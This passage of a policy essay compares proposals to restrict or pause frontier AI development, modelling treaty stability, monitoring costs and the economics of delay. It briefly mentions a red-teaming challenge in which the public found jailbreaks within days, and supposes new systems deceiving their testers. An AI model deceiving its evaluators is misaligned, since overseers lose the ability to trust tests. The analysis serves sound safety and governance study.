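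Alexander concedes one definite loss of freedom, since after 2030 companies could no longer train new models for anyone to download. The duty to publish algorithms is meant to make up for this, but he worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publishing requirement, which would concentrate power instead of spreading it.

His defence works fairly well for chips, but it doesn't extend to a halt. Drug inspectors count pills and don't interview chemists about their ideas or track who employs them. MIRI's draft provides for both for AI researchers. It would directly affect only a small part of the population, but those people would be under surveillance in the ordinary sense of the word. Scher and colleagues reply that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, including of its own citizens, and restricts nuclear research. This shows that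 such powers can exist in a democracy, but also that a government inclined to abuse the new powers could combine them with many existing ones.

The enforcing body would also have considerable power. It could decide what counts as forbidden research, shut down training runs and possibly disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest control by several countries as one safeguard. In the first years, however, only the United States and China would share control, and an agreement between them would leave other countries with little protection.

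MIRI's main defence, that a race would concentrate power more, is weakest if AI develops gradually, with many competitors and no decisive winner. The chip registry and the research police would then create new dangers without preventing worse ones. Alexander argues that tech companies' growing power is already visible and that critics should explain how they would limit it without regulation. This challenge is fair, but it supports dispersing the companies' power more directly than it supports policing research.

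### The danger of war

An agreement that works by making violations visible will also produce false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 700 sites four times a year, and one check in a thousand wrongly suggests a violation. There would be nearly three false alarms a year, or 28 in a decade. Faulty equipment or bad bookkeeping would explain most of them. But leaders who believe that a rival's lead could become decisive within months may feel unable to wait for a full investigation, and a guilty government would also claim that its equipment was faulty.

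A remote halt would help, because leaders could stop a suspicious data centre and restart it later, whereas they can't undo an air strike. But the ability to halt another country's chips becomes a more serious weapon as the economy depends more on AI. In Plan A's story, machines do most of the work by 2035, so switching off a country's chips would halt most of its economy. Each side would have reason to fear the other might use its switch first.

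The threat is also more believable against some countries than others. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably stop a small state's project with sanctions or sabotage. Attacking each other would be far riskier, since both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues expect that states could shut down most data centres without much harm to people nearby, so their draft doesn't require the sites to be far from cities. But retaliation would be a greater danger to those cities than the shutdown itself.

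## How long can a restriction last, and how does it end?

Plan A requires its agreement to last about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, and MIRI's halt might have to last decades. During that time, better algorithms and chips make forbidden systems cheaper to build, covert projects can advance, and governments may change their minds. An agreement can also end because it has achieved its purpose, but few of the people who design restrictions have worked out how to tell when that has happened.

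### Technology, secrecy and politics

A limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a rate at which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train when the agreement begins would take about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP ten years later. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would let someone own without declaring them, could train it in less than a month. If governments slowed research enough to halve the pace of progress, the model would still take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after ten years, and sixteen H100s would need more than 16 years to train it. Even imperfect control over research could therefore make an agreement last much longer.

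The extrapolation may overstate the danger from small projects. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* wrote that it seems rare for a new design to bring a sudden leap while needing far less compute than the leading systems.

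Scott Alexander still expects small hidden projects to become a serious problem within a few decades. He writes in *Introducing Plan A* that governments can slow this with little sacrifice, but that stopping it entirely might take authoritarian controls or a slowdown of the whole economy.

Plan A estimates that a covert project using the missing 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to become decisive. Most of that time would probably go into reaching the level of top human experts. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts superintelligence only two months after that point if nobody slows development down. This is one reason Plan A would publish algorithms but keep the parameters of the best models secret, since a covert project that stole those parameters could skip much of the decade.

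Politics may end an agreement before technology does. Alexander's clearest precedent is nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed the 15-year START treaty in 1991, and the Soviet Union collapsed within months. New START followed in 2010, with a ten-year term and an option to extend it by up to five years. The parties agreed to the extension only days before the treaty would have expired in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's nuclear work in return for sanctions relief, "barely made it two years", in Alexander's words, before the United States left it in 2018 after a change of president.

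These cases support both optimists and pessimists, because thirty years of arms control would be more than enough for Plan A but two years would be useless. Threats from third parties can also end an agreement between two powers. According to Finke, the United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, because it wanted protection from terrorists and "rogue" states. A treaty can also remain in force while its members neglect it. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, 194 parties had to submit new plans by February 2025, but only 57 had done so by September.

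*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A puts the chance of its agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the agreement would have about a 49% chance of reaching 2040 in good order and a 14% chance of lasting thirty years. The real risk could fall as governments got used to inspections, or rise as AI became more valuable. The estimate is a judgment by people who favour the deal, and "seriously impaired" covers milder trouble than collapse, but it helps explain why they don't want to rely on a very long halt.

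### Why a pause gets harder to keep

If one country secretly resumes development during a pause, the other has limited time to respond before it loses its position. Gan models two rival powers to work out how long this window is and how it changes.

If the follower is six months behind when the halt begins and secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which has stopped. This is twice its original lag because most of its progress comes from copying, and as the gap narrows, it has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. In the model, copying closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first.

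The 12-month figure applies only at the start of the pause. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A secret project that starts later has just as far to go but has more chips, so it finishes sooner. After two years of pause, the follower would need only 5.74 months.

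Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to keep the agreement. The model gives each outcome a value on an arbitrary scale. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the country that cheated gets only 1.0, as in a race. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%.

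If the window halves, inspectors must produce findings twice as fast to achieve that 32%, which in the model costs twice as much. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both countries still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
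| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of inspection reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay them. The gap between the two countries' AI is no smaller than on the first day, so anyone who watched only that gap would miss the change.

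In this model, a 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. By Gan's formula, monitoring strict enough to cut its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would cost about 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times what either country gains from cooperating. A race also remains a stable outcome throughout, because neither government has a reason to hold back if it expects the other to race.

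### What lengthens or shortens the window

Gan finds that the agreement lasts longer if both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and let each other check it. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Simulations of a three-year pause suggest that matching the leader's effort would cut the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the risk that remains when both sides cooperate, lowering it from 10% to 6.8%. That makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting, so cooperation holds until month 25.5.

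Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation further, to month 31.8. This protects nearly the whole of the modelled three-year pause, because only about four months then remain and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much as in the main example, the agreement could not begin.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation holds until |
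|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control from a race, not 50% | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

The last row shows that an agreement can be harder to reach when the two sides have equal compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader doesn't depend on copying, so its progress doesn't slow as the gap closes. It would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short a window for an agreement at the normal cost of monitoring. At half that cost, an agreement could begin.

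### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Gan's results seem at first to count against Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. Extending Gan's figures suggests that cooperation in a longer pause would fail after about three years, even if monitoring cost half as much.

But Plan A's compute grows more slowly than that during its pause. Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes the plan's figures, in which compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. In the middle of that range, it doubles every 18 months, a third as fast as Gan assumes. If the main example is roughly scaled to that rate, cooperation might last four or five years, so the pause would be close to the limit of what the model supports.

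Other features of Plan A shorten the window. By 2035 companies everywhere have been publishing their methods for years, and China has more than half as much compute as the United States. When countries are already level, the window depends on how large a lead a cheating country needs to win. If it needs 12 months of progress, Gan's formula gives about two and a half years with the slower growth in compute. If six months is enough, an agreement can't begin without cheaper monitoring.

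The scale of ability in Gan's model also ends roughly where Plan A's pause begins, with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model therefore doesn't cover the step from there to superintelligence, which Plan A says could take two months. A real government might have much less time than the model suggests.

Gan's definition of a successful breakout, on the other hand, may be too pessimistic, because it counts the follower as the winner once it passes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass the leader, but it then has nobody left to copy and does research at only about 13% of the speed the leader would manage. The leader restarts after three years and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Catching up with a paused rival is much easier than going far beyond it, which helps explain how catching up could take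 only months while Plan A's covert project needs more than a decade.

All these dates come from an illustrative calibration. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, along with an 18-month path from automated programming to the top of the scale and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The values Gan assigns to survival and to control over AI are not based on evidence. Testing Plan A this way mostly checks whether some of its authors' beliefs are consistent with each other. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, because more compute will shorten the response window under almost any assumptions.

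### What happens if the agreement breaks down?

When a pause ends badly, the race resumes with the chips and ideas people have accumulated. Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden buildings. By the plan's figures, compute reaches about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

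Unused algorithms add to the danger. Companies in Plan A must publish new methods, even those the Consortium considers too dangerous to use. A country that left the agreement could apply all the forbidden methods at once.

If Plan A fails and a faster race follows, how much worse that is depends on how dangerous the original race was. If the original race would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if limited compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a failed Plan A could make a fairly safe future very dangerous.

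Plan A is designed so that nobody should end up with the chips if the deal breaks down. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes new American data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal ended, each country would move to seize the other's data centres, and each would destroy its own chips to keep its rival from getting them.

Forethought's essay gives reasons to doubt that governments would carry out this threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres after an American violation, because China would lose its own. China would also end up further behind, because the United States' stored chips would give it about ten times as much compute as China, up from about twice as much. A country with chip factories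 and robots could quickly rebuild its data centres, so carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of its physical economy. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would make the threat more believable but false alarms far more dangerous.

Gan's agreement relies on a milder threat, which is to restart development. But with the scenario's own risks in Gan's model, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the cheater continue than join the race. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the monitoring is too expensive. The two threats therefore suit different leaders, because a leader who is terrified of a race may not restart development, while one who isn't has little reason to destroy their own economy.

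Plan A accepts that its deal could fail before anyone solves alignment, but it does not expect a war after such a failure to be worse than an AI-driven war without the plan. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's estimate of how much faster extra compute would make an intelligence explosion, unless it assumes that the chips would be gone.

### Should governments slow algorithms or chips?

Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. A breakdown of the restriction would then release much less stored-up progress. In Gan's model, too, the response window shrinks only because compute grows, so a pause that also froze the chip supply would keep the window at its full 12 months.

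Plan A\*, the compromise that restricts chips but not research, takes a similar approach. Its supporter in the AI Futures Project discussion hopes to gain 15 to 30 years, but that is an informal guess. This estimate also covers only how long the technology would take, so politics could end the arrangement much earlier.

The main argument for Plan A's approach is that bigger computers offer a safer route to capable AI. A very large model can reason in ordinary language. Developers who have to get more ability out of the same hardware may turn to smaller systems that reason in a form people can't read. Better software also leaks to covert projects, which can't copy a data centre. Davidson suggests reducing the leaks by favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, or that run badly on any hardware outside the legal projects.

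According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, says building more data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious worry, inspectors can verify what data centres do, and governments can rely on destroying the compute if the deal fails. Davidson's doubts about the last condition therefore apply to the whole design.

He isn't sure which approach is safer and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either. His best argument is that limiting chips first is easier to reverse. Governments that do so can build more later if software turns out to be the more dangerous route, whereas if they start by building data centres, changing course would mean destroying hugely valuable property, and the owners would fight it. This seems right, although a limit on chips would also create companies and covert projects with a strong interest in finding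 more efficient algorithms.

A reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* thinks today's language models learn deep skills too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion at a predictable time. In this reader's view, the main danger of these models is that they fund an enormous build-up of hardware, which a human researcher with a better idea could one day use. On this view, a restriction should deal mainly with chips and their supply chain, and Plan A would make the problem worse by adding to the hardware.

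### Ending an agreement on purpose

Finke distinguishes between a restriction that breaks down and one that the parties end because it has achieved its purpose, and wants agreements designed to make the second outcome more likely. The precedents offer little help, because none of the treaties in Finke's survey, which covers nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, defines when its purpose has been achieved. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

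An agreement that limits compute can end in stages. Each time the parties meet what Finke calls a relaxation condition, they raise the limit, and a high enough limit in effect ends the agreement. The parties can stop after any step if the results alarm them, which they couldn't do if the agreement ended all at once.

Finke would give a new organisation five years to work out these conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The member states would then have to accept its proposals. This follows the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before agreeing on measures against it. AI moves much faster, so Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the decision about how they end.

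If the members can't agree after five years, they may extend the arrangement by two years or end it. This favors whoever wants to resume, because an extension needs agreement and a government can refuse. Finke mentions letting a chosen subset of members decide, which would prevent one small state from blocking the next phase but would not help if the United States and China disagreed.

A nearby end date also makes cheating less attractive, because the other side will soon restart anyway. Gan's main example implies that a planned pause of about 26 months could hold throughout. When monitoring becomes too expensive at month 18.9, fewer than seven months would be left, and a cheating side would need about seven months to catch up. Finke's five-year term is much longer. A series of short pauses wouldn't solve the problem if chips kept accumulating, because each new pause could hold for less time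 than the last.

### Leaving early

Finke would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the leaders and begins building a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members could leave and resume development before the outsider was ready.

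Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. MIRI's plan to bind nearly every state would bring the world closer to that situation. But a treaty that forbids withdrawal can't physically stop a state from leaving. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and it has built nuclear weapons even though many governments still don't recognise its departure. International law also sometimes lets a state leave a treaty when circumstances have changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider were about to overtake the members.

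An open withdrawal does much less damage than cheating. Four months' notice gives the other members time to prepare, and nobody gets a secret head start. A government that feels trapped is more likely to break the rules in secret, so an easy exit may make an agreement safer even though it shortens the agreement.

### What would prove that it is safe to continue?

The conditions that are easiest to check tend to provide the least evidence that AI has become safe. Anyone can tell when five years have passed, but AI may still be unsafe by then. Governments could count accidents and crimes involving AI, and one database recorded 370 such incidents in 2025. But a year with few incidents involving today's systems would be weak evidence about much more capable ones, and someone who wanted the restriction to continue could stage incidents.

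Direct tests of AI systems are more informative but can mislead. Finke describes one by Zou and colleagues, in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output. They succeeded in many cases, but no tester found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits on the basis of the first result would have been too early.

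Other possible conditions depend on scientific progress. Researchers might learn to identify every concept a model uses to produce its answers, or to extract the algorithms a network has learned and prove mathematically that these obey certain rules. Either would be much stronger evidence than a test, but many developers consider provably safe AI out of reach. Finke doesn't regard any of these conditions as sufficient by itself.

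Before MIRI's halt ends, Scher and colleagues want an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls against misuse, and a single global project that develops AI cautiously under international monitoring. Forming that project may be the hardest condition to meet, because governments would have to create an institution that could become more powerful than any of them. If the project needed a particular country as a member, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

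| | Finke's agreement | Plan A | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | Five years, then possibly two more | Pause from 2035 to about 2040 | Open-ended |
| Evidence for moving on | Conditions that a new organisation proposes | Great confidence that AI of top human level is aligned | Scientific consensus, controls on misuse and a global project |
| Who decides | The member states | The United States and China at first, later the AI systems too | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
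| If they can't agree | The agreement ends | The pause continues | The halt continues |

Plan A sets a demanding standard, but much of the evidence would come from the AI systems whose safety is in question. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander distinguishes two decisions. People must first be very certain that AI of roughly human ability is aligned before they give it powers such as control of nuclear weapons. Moving on to superintelligence then requires a method that provably works for much more capable systems. By then, AI systems would be judging whether anyone had met this higher standard, so people couldn't rely on the second decision if the first was wrong. MIRI's conditions keep people in charge of both decisions, but people might never reach either one.

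### Does a halt have an exit plan?

Supporters of Plan A often object that a halt only postpones the problem. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one of the plan's authors imagined negotiators in 2040 still arguing about how to restart AI development safely and share its power. They seem unlikely ever to agree, and each year gives covert projects more time.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a description of the best version of Plan S, an indefinite halt, in which the world stops first, spends several years working out a safe path and then resumes. Plan A's authors would prefer this to their own plan if they expected the agreement to be stable and thought more capable AI would contribute little to safety.

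Some supporters of a halt would end it through human enhancement. The participant who would use the time to raise human intelligence doesn't think people today should decide when to build superintelligence. One route he suggests is to copy the minds of a few wise people into computers and run them at high speed, trusting them to improve themselves carefully and prevent anyone from building a more dangerous AI. This route would need its own proof of safety, because a copied mind that rewrites itself may not keep the values that made people trust it.

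The timing is difficult too. A researcher who once proposed raising adults' intelligence through gene editing wrote in the same discussion that the proposal was very overoptimistic and would need big breakthroughs. He thinks changing embryos' genes is much more likely to work, probably within a couple of decades. The children would then need about twenty years to grow up, so the first could start work on alignment roughly forty years after the halt began. If an agreement failed at the constant rate that Plan A's 48% estimate implies, it would have about a 7% chance of lasting that long.

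A scientific breakthrough might come sooner. Alignment theorists and researchers who study how existing models work could continue during a halt. Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, but governments could fund the research and review it at fixed intervals, as Finke suggests, without first agreeing on what the solution will look like.

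## How are restricted and unrestricted futures compared?

Comparing a restricted future with an unrestricted one requires measuring lost growth, deaths from disease and a possible catastrophe on the same scale. Economists usually measure how satisfied people are with what they consume. Others measure how many more years people alive today can expect to live, or the chance that humanity has a long future. Depending on the scale, the same forecasts about AI can support either rushing or waiting for decades.

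### Growth against catastrophe

In *The AI Dilemma*, the best-known economic comparison, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress and when it should stop, given that AI might make people much richer but might also kill them all. Markus' Academy (2023), a lecture series that hosted Jones before publication, describes the decision as one made by a "social planner", an imaginary official who weighs everybody's interests. As *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarizes it, the planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year.

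Each extra year of AI makes the survivors richer. It also puts their lives at risk, and people who are already rich have more to lose and less to gain. The planner should therefore continue only while

g > δ × v

where g is the yearly growth in consumption, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year. As people grow richer, v rises until the planner stops.

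How fast v rises depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. The table applies the rule to an illustrative case in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, v starts at 6, and consumption stays constant once the planner switches the AI off.

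| Risk aversion (γ) | Years the planner runs AI | Consumption at the end, where the start = 1 | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

With γ at 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make the survivors 55 times richer. With γ at 2, the planner stops using AI after four and a half years, although the AI is exactly as dangerous. If the annual risk were 2%, none of these planners would use AI at all, because 2% times 6 is 12%, more than the 10% gain.

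This seems to favour restriction for anyone who thinks that people in rich countries gain little from more money. But Jones's planner tolerates much more risk if AI also lengthens lives, because an extra year of life may matter as much as ever to a person who is already too rich to gain much from extra consumption. If a safe AI would double life expectancy, someone who cared only about expected years of life would accept a one-off risk of death of up to 50%. The strongest case for speed may therefore be medical progress rather than economic growth.

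Houlden (2024) summarises Jones's paper for non-economists and extends its model by adding safety research that progresses during a pause and ordinary growth without AI. Both additions should make a pause more attractive. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best length of pause. Its results were only locally optimal, and with the corrected code, a pause was worthwhile in some cases after all.

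Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models how quickly businesses should adopt a new technology. Nobody knows at first how much damage its misuse could do, and industries that depend on it may be unable to give it up after a disaster. In the model, adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up as people learn more. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This supports something like a rising capability ceiling. The model fits misuse better than loss of control, because loss of control could cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it.

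### How long should people now alive wait?

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it. The longer figure is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would raise life expectancy whenever

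(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on defeating ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The 97% shouldn't be read as an acceptable risk. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of the population expected to die. Under the formula, a 97% chance that everybody dies would therefore be as good as the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Few people would agree to the second. An average also doesn't show how few people would benefit. Bostrom's later models account for the fact that most people wouldn't bet their remaining years on a coin toss that might double them.

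Those models also include the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives some of the waiting times that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds best, counted from when somebody could launch superintelligence.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
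| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions in risk are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 50% risk to 45% in the first year. Very fast safety research shortens the wait because the work is done sooner. Very slow research also shortens it, at least when the initial risk is moderate, because people would die during the wait for little gain in safety.

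Some of these answers change greatly with assumptions that have nothing to do with AI. If launching now has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives then makes the best wait 4.4 years. If the risk instead falls by 10% a year, the best wait under all these assumptions is 8.4 years, and launching then has about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

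The basic model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. But 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people is only about 0.76%, because much of the world's population is young. The model therefore roughly triples the number of deaths in the first years. With the actual rate in Bostrom's formula and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years for an initial risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to about 20 years for an initial risk of 50%. These waits are slightly too long, since the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, but the basic model's preference for short delays still comes partly from its high early death rate.

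### Moving quickly and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once someone has built a system capable enough to launch as a superintelligence. Researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. In his examples, the risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, after which progress slows further.

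A pause is most useful in that early period. In one example, the system is five years away and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. The best pause after it arrives is 9 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 5 years if it is 95%. If governments could also choose how fast to develop the system, many of Bostrom's examples favour what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to the system sooner and then pausing.

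Plan A's pause is consistent with the second half of this advice, although at five years it is longer than most of Bostrom's. Plan A departs from the first half by approaching that point slowly, and MIRI's earlier halt departs from both halves. The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers would make the rapid safety gains that Bostrom assumes. If the new systems deceived the people testing them, the first months of the pause could give researchers false confidence instead.

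Bostrom also models tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. In the example where the system is five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another example, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results justify an earlier launch. When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed date. This supports agreements with conditions for moving on, such as Finke's, but only if governments will act on bad results as well as good ones.

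The right launch date also differs between people, and giving extra weight to the old, the ill and the very poor favours a shorter delay. On a rival view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This would give priority to the young, who have most to lose from a failed launch, and would justify a longer wait. Bostrom rejects that view because old age would no longer mean frailty and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

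### If future generations count

A delay looks much easier to justify to someone who gives equal weight to people not yet born. Suppose humanity could have an excellent future lasting a million years. Losing ten of those years would remove about one part in 100,000 of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by as little as 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be right if they lowered the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper leaves this view aside, and he writes that the planned analysis of it might never get done.

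Delaying superintelligence also carries risk, because asteroids, pandemics and wars could end humanity's future in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these background dangers against the single large risk of launching superintelligence. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as the background dangers would lower the chance of surviving that year.

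The rule shows how much the choice of whom to count matters. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. The table compares Bostrom's basic model with Binder's rule at two assumed levels of background danger.

| Whose interests count | Yearly background danger | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% chance of dying | 9.4 years | 19% |
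| All generations | 1% chance of extinction | 17 years | 9% |
| All generations | 0.1% chance of extinction | 38 years | 1% |

Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people should accept even more risk, since they will die anyway if they wait too long. Better safety methods may therefore not always make the world safer, because a leader who would never launch at a 30% risk might launch at 10%, while someone concerned for all generations would keep waiting.

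Bostrom's narrower standard is arguably closer to how governments decide, since they rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But most voters would probably regard human extinction as worse than eight billion separate deaths. Many parents would also accept some risk to their own lives to protect their children. Bostrom thinks such feelings roughly cancel out because younger people also want their parents and grandparents to live. That reasoning applies to people with living relatives, and it leaves out any wish for humanity to continue after them.

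### A break-even calculation

A small formula can show which disagreements matter most. The calculation that follows is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers. Give a good future a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let p be the risk of catastrophe without restriction and r the risk if a restriction holds. Let c be the chance that the restriction collapses and the risk returns to p, and let d be the share of the good future's value that people lose through delay. Restriction is the better choice if

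(1 − d) × [(1 − c)(1 − r) + c(1 − p)] > 1 − p

Suppose p is 0.75, r is 0.40 and c is 0.48. The bracketed term is then 0.52 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.432, and the chance of a good future without restriction is 0.25. Restriction is therefore better if delay reduces the value of a good future by less than about 42%. If p is 0.25 and r is 0.10, with c unchanged, the bracketed term is 0.828 and the chance without restriction is 0.75, so the limit falls to about 9%.

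| Input | Where it comes from | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75 | The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan uses | That a judgment about one scenario applies generally |
| r = 0.40 | The same example, for domestic rules that cap each company's risk | That a treaty would do about as well |
| c = 0.48 | Plan A's reported chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years | That every impaired agreement fails completely |
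| p = 0.25 | A lower case that Gan tests | That it is a reasonable optimistic figure |
| r = 0.10 | No estimate | The whole figure |

Gan also assumes a 10% risk when two countries cooperate, and pairs it with a 40% risk in a race.

Whether restriction stays below the limit depends on the losses from delay, which differ across the three scales. Plan A postpones superintelligence by about ten years. At today's death rate, about 7.6% of the people now alive would die in that time. For someone who discounts the future, the main loss is that the benefits arrive ten years later.

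| How people value a ten-year delay | Share of value lost (d) | If p = 0.75 | If p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of a million years | 0.00001 | Restrict | Restrict |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | 0.08 | Restrict | Restrict, narrowly |
| People now alive, at Bostrom's 2.5% a year | 0.22 | Restrict | Don't restrict |
| Benefits discounted at 3% a year | 0.26 | Restrict | Don't restrict |
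| Benefits discounted at 8% a year, as in RAND's main case | 0.54 | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |

The last two rows overstate the loss somewhat, because they leave out the value of the ordinary lives people would lead during the delay. They still show that someone who thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome could oppose restriction just because they use a commercial discount rate, and that someone who puts the risk at 25% could support it if they count future generations.

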